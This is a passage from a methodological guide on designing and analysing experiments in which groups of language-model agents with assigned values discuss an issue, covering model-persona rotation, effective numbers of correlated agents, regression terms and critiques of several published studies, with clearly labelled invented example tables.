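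With two models in a simulation, an agent's own model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments received per post, and its persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The model's share may have been larger with four partly because every four-model simulation included both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral-Small, the least popular, while most two-model simulations didn't include both. The number of comments a post receives is also a very different outcome from whether a value survives. The study is useful here mainly because it shows that the rotation works in practice.

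To try this on the helmet question, suppose that the city can leave helmets optional, make them compulsory or give them away free. Agents that value liberty prefer the first option, agents that value safety the second and agents that value fairness to poorer residents the third. Each group has one lone agent and four agents with a different value. The models are A, B and C, and the percentages are invented survival rates for the lone agent's position:

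| Lone agent's value and its opponents' | Lone agent on A | Lone agent on B | Lone agent on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty against safety | 44% (majority on A) | 36% (majority on C) | 10% (majority on B) |
| Safety against fairness | 76% (majority on C) | 50% (majority on B) | 24% (majority on A) |
| Fairness against liberty | 60% (majority on B) | 34% (majority on A) | 26% (majority on C) |

Each model holds each value once as the lone agent and once as the majority. The designer can then describe survival as

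survival = overall average + lone agent's value + lone agent's model + majority's model.

Averaging each row gives 30% for liberty, 50% for safety and 40% for fairness. Each average includes all three models both as the lone agent and as the majority, so a model that rarely changes its position can't skew the comparison between values. Averaging each column gives 60% for lone agents on A, 40% on B and 20% on C. Lone agents survive 34% of the time against majorities on A, 40% against B and 46% against C.

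A designer who always assigned liberty to model A, safety to model B and fairness to model C would see only the 44%, 50% and 26% rates on the table's diagonal. Fairness would look like the most fragile value. The full rotation shows that liberty is the most fragile, and that fairness looked weak only because it was on model C.

The experiment should vary the majority's model separately, because an agent's partners can matter as much as its own model. In Roytburg and Ippolito's two-model simulations, knowing which other model was present raised the share of variation explained from 10.2% to 27.8%.

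### What the rotation can't separate and what it costs

The nine arrangements are enough only if the effects add up. A default position breaks this assumption because it helps one value and hurts another on the same model. If model A favours liberty, B safety and C fairness, the lone agents on the diagonal will survive unusually often. But those are also the only three groups in which the lone agent shares its model with the majority, so the designer can't tell whether the default or the shared model is responsible.

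Separating the effect of the value from the effect of the model requires testing each of the nine pairings of value and model against a majority on each of the three models, which makes 27 arrangements. These test each value against only one opposing value. Adding the reverse contests, such as safety against liberty, doubles the total to 54.

With five agents that each answer once alone and twice in discussion, a group requires 15 calls to a model. At 100 groups per arrangement, the number of calls for one issue is:

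| Design | Arrangements | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rotation | 9 | 13,500 |
| Every majority model | 27 | 40,500 |
| Every majority model and both directions | 54 | 81,000 |

In the basic rotation, each average is calculated from 300 groups and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The designer also has to measure each model's default position and check all nine pairings of persona and model before any discussion starts. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations took about 3,500 GPU hours, even though their three-model runs covered only three of the six possible model orders for each starting condition.

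Testing one issue is unlikely to be enough. When Bandaru and colleagues compared debates with different models in the three roles, average attitudes differed significantly in all three comparisons on illegal immigration but in only one of the three on abortion. With a fixed budget, a designer will usually learn more by running the basic rotation on several issues with different defaults than by running all 54 arrangements on one.

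Some models may be unable to hold some personas. If model C can't hold the liberty persona and the designer leaves out only that pairing, the average for liberty will exclude a difficult model that the averages for the other values include. It is safer to drop either model C or liberty from the whole rotation and report the failure. The designer should also give all the models the same length limit and record their reasoning settings. Even then, three models are a small sample, and they may lean the same way on many issues.

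### Fine-tuned variants of one model

A designer with access to a model's weights can instead train three copies of it, one toward each value, and put them in the same group without persona prompts. The copies have the same size and original training, so one is less likely to win just because it is more capable. This also suits an experiment about dispositions, since the values are trained into the models.

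Fine-tuning can also introduce unintended differences. One of Taubenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuned versions, for example, lost general knowledge. If the liberty examples are more forceful than the safety examples, the liberty copy may learn to argue more stubbornly as well as to value liberty. Matching the examples for length and tone reduces this risk, and training another copy on neutral text would show the effect of the training itself. Each copy should still serve in both the minority and the majority.

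Fine-tuned copies also keep most of the original model's habits, so the designer has to repeat the experiment with another original model before making a claim about models in general. The nearest evidence comes from Qian's groups of models in the GPT-5.6 family. In two-member debates with hostile instructions, 23.0% of their replies leaned toward disagreement, which is closer to the 12.0% for copies of one model than to the 43.7% for models from different developers. Qian didn't choose the GPT-5.6 models for their values, so copies trained to disagree about helmets might behave differently.

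## Estimating how independent the agents are

Models from different developers can express similar opinions because they are trained on overlapping text and in similar ways. A designer who puts three models in a group therefore needs to estimate how many independent opinions they provide. The designer also needs this estimate for copies of one model, and for agents that have talked to one another.

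### The effective number of agents

Suppose that n agents each rate their support for compulsory helmets, that every rating has variance σ², and that any two agents' ratings have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

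The average of m independent ratings has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of agents:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five copies of a model with an assumed correlation of 0.9 count as 5/4.6, or about 1.09 agents. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.771 between the forecasting errors of three models, so they count as 3/2.542, or about 1.18. Extra agents help little because n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 for the copies and 1.30 for the forecasters. Spiro's reported effective size of about 1.3 is this upper limit rather than the value for three models.

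Other measured correlations come from language models used as judges to label texts or grade answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines ten judges that compare pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) examines 21 model-prompt combinations that check product labels.

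| Agents | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model (assumed) | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Three forecasting models (Spiro) | 0.771 | 1.18 |
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| 21 judges (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.206 | 3.5 |

In the *SynthAVE* data, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, five judges from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges, and five from different families to 2.1. Changing the model therefore added more independence than changing the prompt, although these prompts didn't assign opposing values.

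The formula assumes that all the answers have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation. Kohli's pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so Kohli also divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a method that allows unequal correlations. The result was 2.16, almost the same as the formula's 2.18. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when variances differ, the formula describes the average of standardized errors and no longer gives the exact variance ratio for raw errors.

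The effective number also describes only the precision of an average. Five agents with an effective number of 1.09 can still include a dissenter. Agents with opposing personas may give negatively correlated answers, and the formula can then return more than n because opposite answers cancel out in the average, not because the group holds extra opinions.

A designer also has to decide what varies when calculating ρ. Suppose a model says yes 97.5% of the time on half of a set of issues and 2.5% of the time on the other half. Two separate copies' answers have a correlation of 0.90 across the whole set. On the helmet question alone, the correlation is zero, because each copy draws its answer separately from the same default position. Five answers about helmets are five observations of that model's default rather than five opinions.

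### Why 20 runs of five agents are not 100 observations

Once agents read one another's messages, their final answers can be positively correlated within a run, even on a single issue. The formula applies to each run. If the correlation within a group is 0.8, five agents count as 5/4.2, or about 1.19, independent agents, and 20 runs provide about 24 independent answers instead of 100. If every group ends unanimous, the 20 runs provide exactly 20.

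If 60% of the agents end on yes, treating all 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.8, the correct figure is 10 points. A difference between two protocols could therefore look convincing only because the standard error was underestimated.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls this mistake pseudoreplication. In its example, a researcher measures a million data packets in one network simulation and treats them as a million experiments. The guide recommends summarizing each run with one number, such as the share of agents ending on yes, and then comparing the runs. The designer also doesn't have to estimate the correlation within runs, which is hard to do precisely with only 20 runs.

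A survival rate based on a lone agent in each group already has one observation per run. Dependence between agents in the same run becomes a problem when a group contains two liberty agents, or when the designer counts how many majority agents changed their minds.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of a model stay comparable after they interact. Groups of eight copies of a Qwen model spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget. Half of each group had one private briefing and half had another. The agents filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. In two budget scenarios, their scores shifted by about 0.92 points more than those of agents that had the same briefings but no discussion, an average of about 0.18 points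 for each of the questionnaire's five traits.

Zheng and colleagues counted each run, rather than each agent, as one observation, so they compared eight runs with discussion (64 agents) to five without (40 agents). In one scenario, every run with discussion showed a larger average shift than any run without. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five produces a difference that large, so p is about 0.0008. This makes the effect credible even with few independent observations.

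But talking to others may not be the main cause. Agents that wrote privately for the same number of calls shifted by about 0.7 points more than agents that did nothing. The remaining 0.2 points could be due to chance in both scenarios. The study measured how far agents moved, not how similar their answers became, so it gives no value of ρ for the formula. The case for treating a run as one unit rests on the agents' shared history, which they have even if the discussion barely changes them.

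Independent runs may still cover only a few models, prompts or issues. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) uses 12 matched blocks of runs as replicates in its original comparisons. It acknowledges that blocks with identical starting prompts show how much a model's output varies from a fixed input and don't test the result in different environments. Similarly, 20 discussions about helmets provide 20 observations of one model on one issue.

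*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing the unit of analysis to suit the claim. The unit can be the run when the claim is about how reliably one model behaves, but it is the model when the claim compares models. Running 300 groups on three models gives a precise estimate for each model but only three observations about models in general.

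### Shared mistakes between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and compares each pair of models only on questions that both answered wrongly. This stops two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are usually right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
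|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a company adds only two percentage points. For one pair of models, from Google and Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A designer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore be choosing three unusually similar models.

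The 60% is an agreement rate, not a correlation, so it can't replace ρ in the formula. The random baseline is also too low, because if one wrong answer looks plausible and the other two look absurd, even unrelated models will tend to choose the plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for such tempting answers. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The expected rate is

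E = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the rate at which the other models' wrong answers coincide. The corrected score is

κ = (observed rate − E) / (1 − E).

For example, suppose each model is wrong 40% of the time and h is 60%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 25% of the cases where at least one is wrong, so E is 15%. An observed rate of 40% then gives a κ of 0.29.

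The correction removes the effect of tempting wrong answers but not all of the effect of shared difficulty. Suppose both models get every question right on the easy half of a test and miss 80% of the hard half, with independent errors on each question. Their overall error rates are still 40%, but both are now wrong in 67% of the cases in which at least one is. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the observed rate is 40% and κ is again 0.29. Part of any positive κ may therefore arise only because some questions are hard for every model.

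To test whether question difficulty explained the correlation between the judges' errors, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the similarity between the nine judges.

Tieman and Markou wanted to use ordinary writing to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much of one response a file compressor could reuse when compressing another. They compared this with the result for scrambled versions of the same texts, so that the measure reflected how a model orders its text rather than which characters it uses. They call the resulting difference between models inferred generative-process diversity.

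Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. The relationship is weak, but it could help a designer choose between models whose weights and training data are secret. Difference in meaning alone had no clear relationship with shared errors after controlling for accuracy.

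The 38 models form 703 pairs. Each model appears in 37 of them, and one unusual model can affect all 37, so the pairs are not independent observations. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling models rather than pairs.

### Forecasts of the same event

Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of the events in 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had a correlation of 0.822 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.748 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation, which was then 0.781.

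Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise. But subtracting the same outcome from every forecast creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasters. Suppose two people write down random probabilities that have nothing to do with each other or with the events. Their errors then have a correlation of

Var(outcome) / [Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)].

If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04, and the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. That is higher than the average for Spiro's three models. The example shows why zero is the wrong baseline, though 0.86 isn't the right one for these models either, because real forecasts carry some information about the events.

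Spiro describes the correlation between the models' errors as about three to five times higher than the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That range comes from an earlier study by Mannes and colleagues, not from people forecasting these 568 events, and Spiro doesn't say whether that study defined error in the same way. If people forecast the same events, their errors would also depend on shared outcomes, so the multiple may largely reflect a difference in measurement.

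A fairer test would correlate individual people's errors on the same questions. Researchers could also correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is the same within each set, so it can't make the forecasts correlate, although shared information about the events still can.

The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' third dataset. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences between pairs of models. Any peculiarity in the human rating affects both models' differences and makes the models look more alike.

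Kohli compares models and people on the same questions and reports an effective number of 5.79 for human annotators and 2.18 for the models. This comparison may favor people, because the majority of human annotators defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Writing tasks have no single correct answer, which makes them closer to value questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned the responses into vectors, as Yao did with opinions, and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical.

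The average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models share training influences.

These scores need a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired responses, but most of those pairs answer different requests. They now describe that figure as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed many of the same responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to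 a river and another to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

So a high score may reflect little more than a shared request. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs that expressed different ideas, so this baseline doesn't fully explain the high scores. They also confirmed that one idea can dominate. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river.

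Neither study can show whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is an old human metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

As with the persona texts, a high similarity score doesn't show that two answers take the same side on a value question, so it can't serve as ρ in the formula.

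### Measuring similarity on value questions

Studies of correlated error don't carry over directly to minority-value experiments, because value questions have no correct answer to measure errors against. If three models all support compulsory helmets, that doesn't show that they share a mistake. Models may also agree on an issue, such as wearing seat belts, simply because almost everyone does.

A workable substitute is to measure each model's position on many issues, subtract the average human position on each issue, and correlate the differences. Here are some invented results for models without personas, with each figure giving the share of answers that support the rule:

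| Issue | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cycle helmets for adults | 60% | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Compulsory seat belts in back seats | 90% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| A tax on sugary drinks | 45% | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| A ban on swimming in the city's river | 30% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The raw positions of models A and C correlate at 0.63, mainly because both strongly support seat belts. After the designer subtracts the human averages, the correlation is −0.98. Model A is stricter than people about helmets and more relaxed about swimming, while model C is the reverse. Models A and B still correlate at 0.97, so adding B to a group that already contains A would contribute hardly any new opinions. Four issues are enough to illustrate the method, but a real estimate needs dozens, with wordings that propose each side equally often.

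Subtracting the same human averages from both models' positions could create a correlation if the positions don't follow those averages, just as subtracting the same outcome did for the forecasts. To avoid this, the designer can fit a straight line that predicts each model's positions from the human averages, then correlate the residuals. In this example, the correlations hardly change, at 0.98 for A and B and −0.98 for A and C.

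The average subtracted from each agent's answers shouldn't be calculated from those same agents. If the designer subtracts the average of three models from each of the three, the differences on every issue add up to zero. If the differences have equal variances, their average pairwise correlation is −1/(n − 1) for n models, or −0.5 for three, however alike the models are.

The human sample should also be used for comparison. The designer can calculate the issue averages from one half of the sample and the correlations between individuals from the other. Randomly chosen people will have an average correlation close to zero, because the averages came from people like them. Comparing the models with people who share a political party or a profession is more informative. If the three models correlate as strongly as members of one party do, the group has roughly the variety of opinion found within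 a party.

Comparing models with people requires the same kind of data from both. A person usually answers each question once, while a model's position may be an average of 100 answers. Averaging reduces random variation and so tends to strengthen correlations. The designer should therefore use one sampled answer per question from each model. The designer also needs some assurance that the human participants didn't have a language model answer for them.

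The same measure works for agents with personas, provided they answer before any discussion. Suppose the liberty and safety personas each run on models A and B. If the liberty agent on A answers more like the safety agent on A than like the liberty agent on B, the model influences its positions more than the persona does.

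## Analysing the results and judging a published study

To work out why some agents kept their assigned position and others didn't, the designer can use a regression to estimate the effects of the model, the value, the issue and being outnumbered, each while holding the others constant. This works only if the design varied them separately. A single survival rate combines all four effects, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

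### A statistical model of survival

The outcome is whether an agent that held its assigned position before the discussion still holds it at the end. The designer records this for majority agents too, since the effect of being outnumbered is the difference between them and the minority agents. In log-odds, the model is

log-odds of keeping the position = baseline + issue + model + value + minority + default + (model × value) + (minority × model) + (minority × value) + (minority × default) + run.

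The minority term applies only to outnumbered agents, and the default term only to agents whose assigned position matches their model's default. A product such as minority × model is an interaction, which lets the effect of being outnumbered differ between models.

| Term | What it measures | Can we estimate it if all agents share one model? | Can we estimate it if each value has its own model? |
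|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Whether all agents change position more readily on some questions | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Whether one model keeps any position more often than another | No | Only combined with value |
| Value | Whether agents keep one value more often than another | Yes, if defaults differ between issues | Only combined with model |
| Minority | The effect of being outnumbered | Yes, if the values swap sides | Yes, if the values swap sides |
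| Default | The effect of having the model's default on the agent's side | Yes, if defaults differ between issues | Yes, if defaults differ between issues |
| Model × value | Whether one model holds a particular value unusually well | No | No |
| Minority × model | Whether being outnumbered matters more on one model | No | Only combined with minority × value |
| Minority × value | Whether being outnumbered harms one value more | Yes, if the values swap sides and defaults differ | Only combined with minority × model |
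| Minority × default | Whether being outnumbered matters more for agents that oppose their default | Yes, if the values swap sides and defaults differ | Yes, if the values swap sides and defaults differ |
| Run | How similar the outcomes are within one discussion | Yes, with several agents per run | Yes, with several agents per run |

Suppose that liberty agents always run on model A and safety agents on model B, and that safety agents do better by 1.0 in log-odds. The values could account for the whole gap, or model B could add 1.5 while safety subtracts 0.5. More runs can't separate the two effects, because every run contains the same pairing. Some statistical software drops one term and assigns the whole gap to the other, so a published table can list a "value effect" that is partly or wholly a model effect.

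The designer also has to decide whether to treat issues, runs and models as fixed or random effects. A fixed effect gives each issue its own estimate, while a random effect treats the issues as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. Random effects usually suit issues and runs. Models are harder, because most experiments include so few. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of conversation memory, treated its six models as fixed and then repeated the analysis with a random effect, but six models give only a very imprecise estimate of the variation between models. With two or three models, a fixed effect is safer, and the conclusions then apply only to those models.

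Published regressions are often simpler. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested one with a single fixed effect for group discussion and random effects for the moral dilemma and the run. This regression can show whether discussion changes moral judgments, but a minority-value experiment also needs the other terms.

Some terms need more data than the experiment provides. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It has only one score for each combination, so it leaves out the three-way interaction, which it could not separate from noise. The run term has the same problem if the designer counts only one lone agent per discussion.

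*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of machine translation, tried regressions in which effects could vary by model but got singular fits, meaning the data couldn't support all the variation in the regression. It reported a simpler regression and put the details of the failed ones in its repository. A minority-value experiment that gets singular fits should do the same, because a regression without model-specific effects assumes the effects are equal across models, so it can't show that they are.

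### An invented example

Suppose that each group runs entirely on model A or entirely on model B and discusses compulsory helmets. Without a persona, model A usually supports the rule and model B usually opposes it. On each model, the designer runs 100 groups with a lone liberty agent and 100 with a lone safety agent. Here are the shares of agents that kept their position:

| Assigned value | Place in the group | Model A | Model B | Average |
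|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Minority | 18% | 62% | 40% |
| Safety | Minority | 65% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Liberty | Majority | 69% | 94% | 81.5% |
| Safety | Majority | 95% | 71% | 83% |

A report that gave only the averages would conclude that the minority's value makes no difference. The gap between liberty and safety is 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 4. But a lone safety agent does 47 points better than a lone liberty agent on model A and 42 points worse on model B. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

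47 − (−42) = 89 points.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, given its standard error of about 9 points. A city that read only the averages and then ran its consultation on model A would lose most of the objections based on liberty.

Whether being outnumbered matters more when an agent opposes its default depends on the scale. It seems to in percentage points, since being in the minority lowers the share of liberty agents who keep their position by 51 points on model A, where they oppose the default, and by 32 on model B. But on both models, their odds of keeping their position are about ten times higher in the majority than in the minority (2.23 against 0.22 on model A, and 15.7 against 1.63 on model B). The regression would therefore find almost no minority × default interaction.

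Both scales are valid, but they suit different questions. A city that wants to know how many objections are lost needs percentage points, while log-odds suit a study of how the influences combine. If a report gives the rates, readers can calculate the effect on either scale.

A short formula reproduces all eight rates to within three points:

log-odds of keeping the position = 0.8 − 2.3 (if in the minority) + 2.0 (if the default is on the agent's side).

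The formula has no separate terms for value or model. With only one issue, the designer can't tell whether the default caused the model × value interaction or whether model A is bad at playing liberty agents. Adding an issue with the opposite default, such as river swimming, lets the designer tell the two apart.

### Reading interactions in published results

It's easy to misread a regression table by looking only at a factor's own term and ignoring its interactions. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of people and language models on reasoning tasks. The term for being a language model is 0.13 and not statistically significant, but with the usual coding it applies only to the comparison prompt. Its interaction with the experimental prompt is −3.19, so the difference in log-odds with that prompt is 0.13 − 3.19 = −3.06.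 The models' odds of answering correctly were therefore about a twentieth of people's, though a reader who saw only the first term might conclude that the two performed equally well.

A small difference between models' averages can be just as misleading. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, found that differences between 12 models explained 2.6% of the variation and differences between test items explained 6.6%. Those figures describe overall averages. In the invented table, lone agents survive 41.5% of the time on model A and 41% on model B, so the averages would make the model seem irrelevant even though it reverses the result.

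If a regression leaves out interactions, their effects end up in the unexplained remainder. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) uses such a regression and warns against treating the remainder as pure noise from repeated runs.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) fits a separate regression for each model, which makes opposite effects easy to see. Readers should still look for a test of the difference between the models, because an effect can be significant on one model and not on another even when the two estimates are nearly the same.

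### What each design permits

| Design | What the results can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one side | How often this value survives when outnumbered, on this model and issue | Whether numbers, the default or the persona caused the loss |
| One model, both sides | How survival depends on which value is outnumbered, and the average across both values | Whether other models behave the same way. With one issue, also whether the default or the persona text explains the gap |
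| Mixed models, fixed roles | How well this particular combination of models and roles works | Whether the models or the roles are responsible |
| Mixed models, rotated roles | Which differences between values recur across the models tested | Results on other models, and any interactions the rotation was too small to separate |
| Any of these with a human comparison | How closely the agents' results match people's on the same task | Why they match, and everything the underlying design left open |

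None of these designs can attribute a change to the other agents without a no-peer control.

If a study also claims that its agents resemble people, the resemblance may hold only for averages, as in the survey simulations described earlier. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 detailed personas of survey participants. Across 133 questions, the model's average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's. But after the researchers subtracted each question's average, its predictions explained only 4.4% of the remaining differences between individuals. Minorities consist of people who differ from the average, so a match on averages is weak evidence that agents resemble them.

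The model did better on questions about support for policies, which are closer to the helmet case. On those questions, it recovered about a quarter of the variation that came from a particular person's view of a particular question, compared with less than 1% on questions outside the policy task.

The comparison also assumes that the survey measures the same thing in people and in models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls for evidence of this before researchers compare the two groups' average scores. If a model avoids the ends of every rating scale, its average may differ from people's even when its opinions don't.

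### Minority Sentinel

*Minority Sentinel* is an attempt to make group answers more accurate. Three agents answered 1,754 questions from six public tests, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one in 686 cases, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them. The researchers trained a small classifier, which isn't a language model, to recognise from the debate records when the lone agent was right and overturn the vote.

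Each model had one fixed role. GPT-4o-mini was the auditor, told to hold firm. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a balanced analyst, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the more easily swayed challenger. If GPT-4o-mini holds out alone more often than Claude, we can't tell whether the model or the role caused it.

For the accuracy goal, this hardly matters. The questions have correct answers, and anyone who runs the same models in the same roles only needs to know whether overturning votes helps. The classifier overturned 39 votes correctly and 9 wrongly, so the net gain was

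(39 − 9) / 1,754 = 1.7%.

When GPT-4o read the debates and decided which votes to overturn, it was right 70 times and wrong 94 times, a net loss of 1.4%. The classifier's gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. The best single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.1%.

The fixed roles become a problem when someone changes the models or the prompts. One of the classifier's inputs is whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout. An auditor that keeps its answer is following its prompt, but a challenger that does so has resisted arguments that its prompt says might sway it, so its persistence could be better evidence that the answer is correct. The classifier can't allow for this because its inputs don't include which agent is alone.

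GPT-4o-mini was the lone agent in six of the nine wrong reversals, but this is only weak evidence of the problem. If all three agents were equally likely to be alone, some agent would still account for six or more of the nine about 13% of the time. The auditor's instructions also probably make the auditor the lone agent more often than the others. A better test would train the classifier on one assignment of roles and evaluate it after rotating them.

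The results provide little evidence about whether minority positions survive debate, because the debate prompt instructed every agent not to change its answer just because others disagreed, and the study had no condition without that instruction.

### Human Values Matter

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how values affect a simulated town. Residents work in three factories and need about one unit of resources a day to survive. They can also give resources away, spend them to add new residents, or attack one another. The values come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists ten values and is widely used in psychology.

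The researchers induced each value with a short text in the part of the prompt that describes the resident's role. They describe this method as free of role-playing directives, yet the shared prompt includes an instruction for every resident to stay fully in character, repeated in capital letters. The "without" condition also does more than remove a value. Residents "without" benevolence read that they reject it and act with indifference toward others' needs, which is an opposing value.

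Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts with two questionnaires. On one of them, which runs from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Value | No value prompt | "With" prompt | "Without" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o scores close to the maximum on benevolence by default, so the "with" prompt barely changes its score, while the "without" prompt reverses it. A few residents who reject benevolence are therefore a minority that opposes the model's default.

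The prompts may also have changed more than the intended value. Schwartz's theory predicts which other values should rise or fall when one changes, and about half moved in the predicted direction (scores of 0.47 to 0.51 out of 1). Random movements would score about the same, though the researchers call these scores high. They do acknowledge that they can't guarantee a prompt changes only one value.

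In the main experiments, all residents ran on GPT-4o. The researchers repeated some of these experiments with Mistral Medium 3 and found similar patterns, but every town ran on a single model.

To study the effect of prevalence, Zhang and colleagues gave a value prompt to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the residents and no value prompt to the rest. They ran three towns at each level, each starting with 15 residents. The outcome was the town's average population over time, relative to its starting size. Towns generally did worse as more residents rejected benevolence and better as more rejected tradition.

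This supports a claim about towns of GPT-4o agents under scarcity: the share of residents with a given value prompt can affect how many residents the town sustains. It doesn't show whether a minority value survives, because the experiment measures the survival of the population. The prompt also restates each resident's value at every step, so a resident can't lose it as easily as an agent that has to remember its position. The population figure doesn't isolate the effect of being outnumbered either. If every indifferent resident does the same amount of harm, a town with more of them will do worse whether they are a minority or a majority.

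The evidence for tipping points, where a small change in the share causes a sudden change in the outcome, is weaker. The main text puts the sudden change at about 25% for prompts rejecting benevolence, but the appendix puts it at about 50% for benevolence in general. Five levels with three runs each provide too little data to resolve this. The share is also defined as the probability that a resident receives the prompt. If the software draws separately for each resident, a town of 15 at the 25% level could easily have anywhere from one to seven residents with the prompt. At the 50% level, residents with the prompt would be the minority in only half the towns. The researchers warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

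To adapt this experiment to a minority value, researchers would state the value only at the start, then test each surviving resident's choices at the end. They would count deaths separately, because a value can disappear from a town when the residents who hold it starve, even if none of them changes its mind.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can check for these problems only if the report contains enough detail, and many reports don't. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents. On items about how the software builds prompts and interprets answers, the papers left something open 77% of the time. One person did all the coding, so the figure is approximate. A report on a minority-value experiment should include at least the following:

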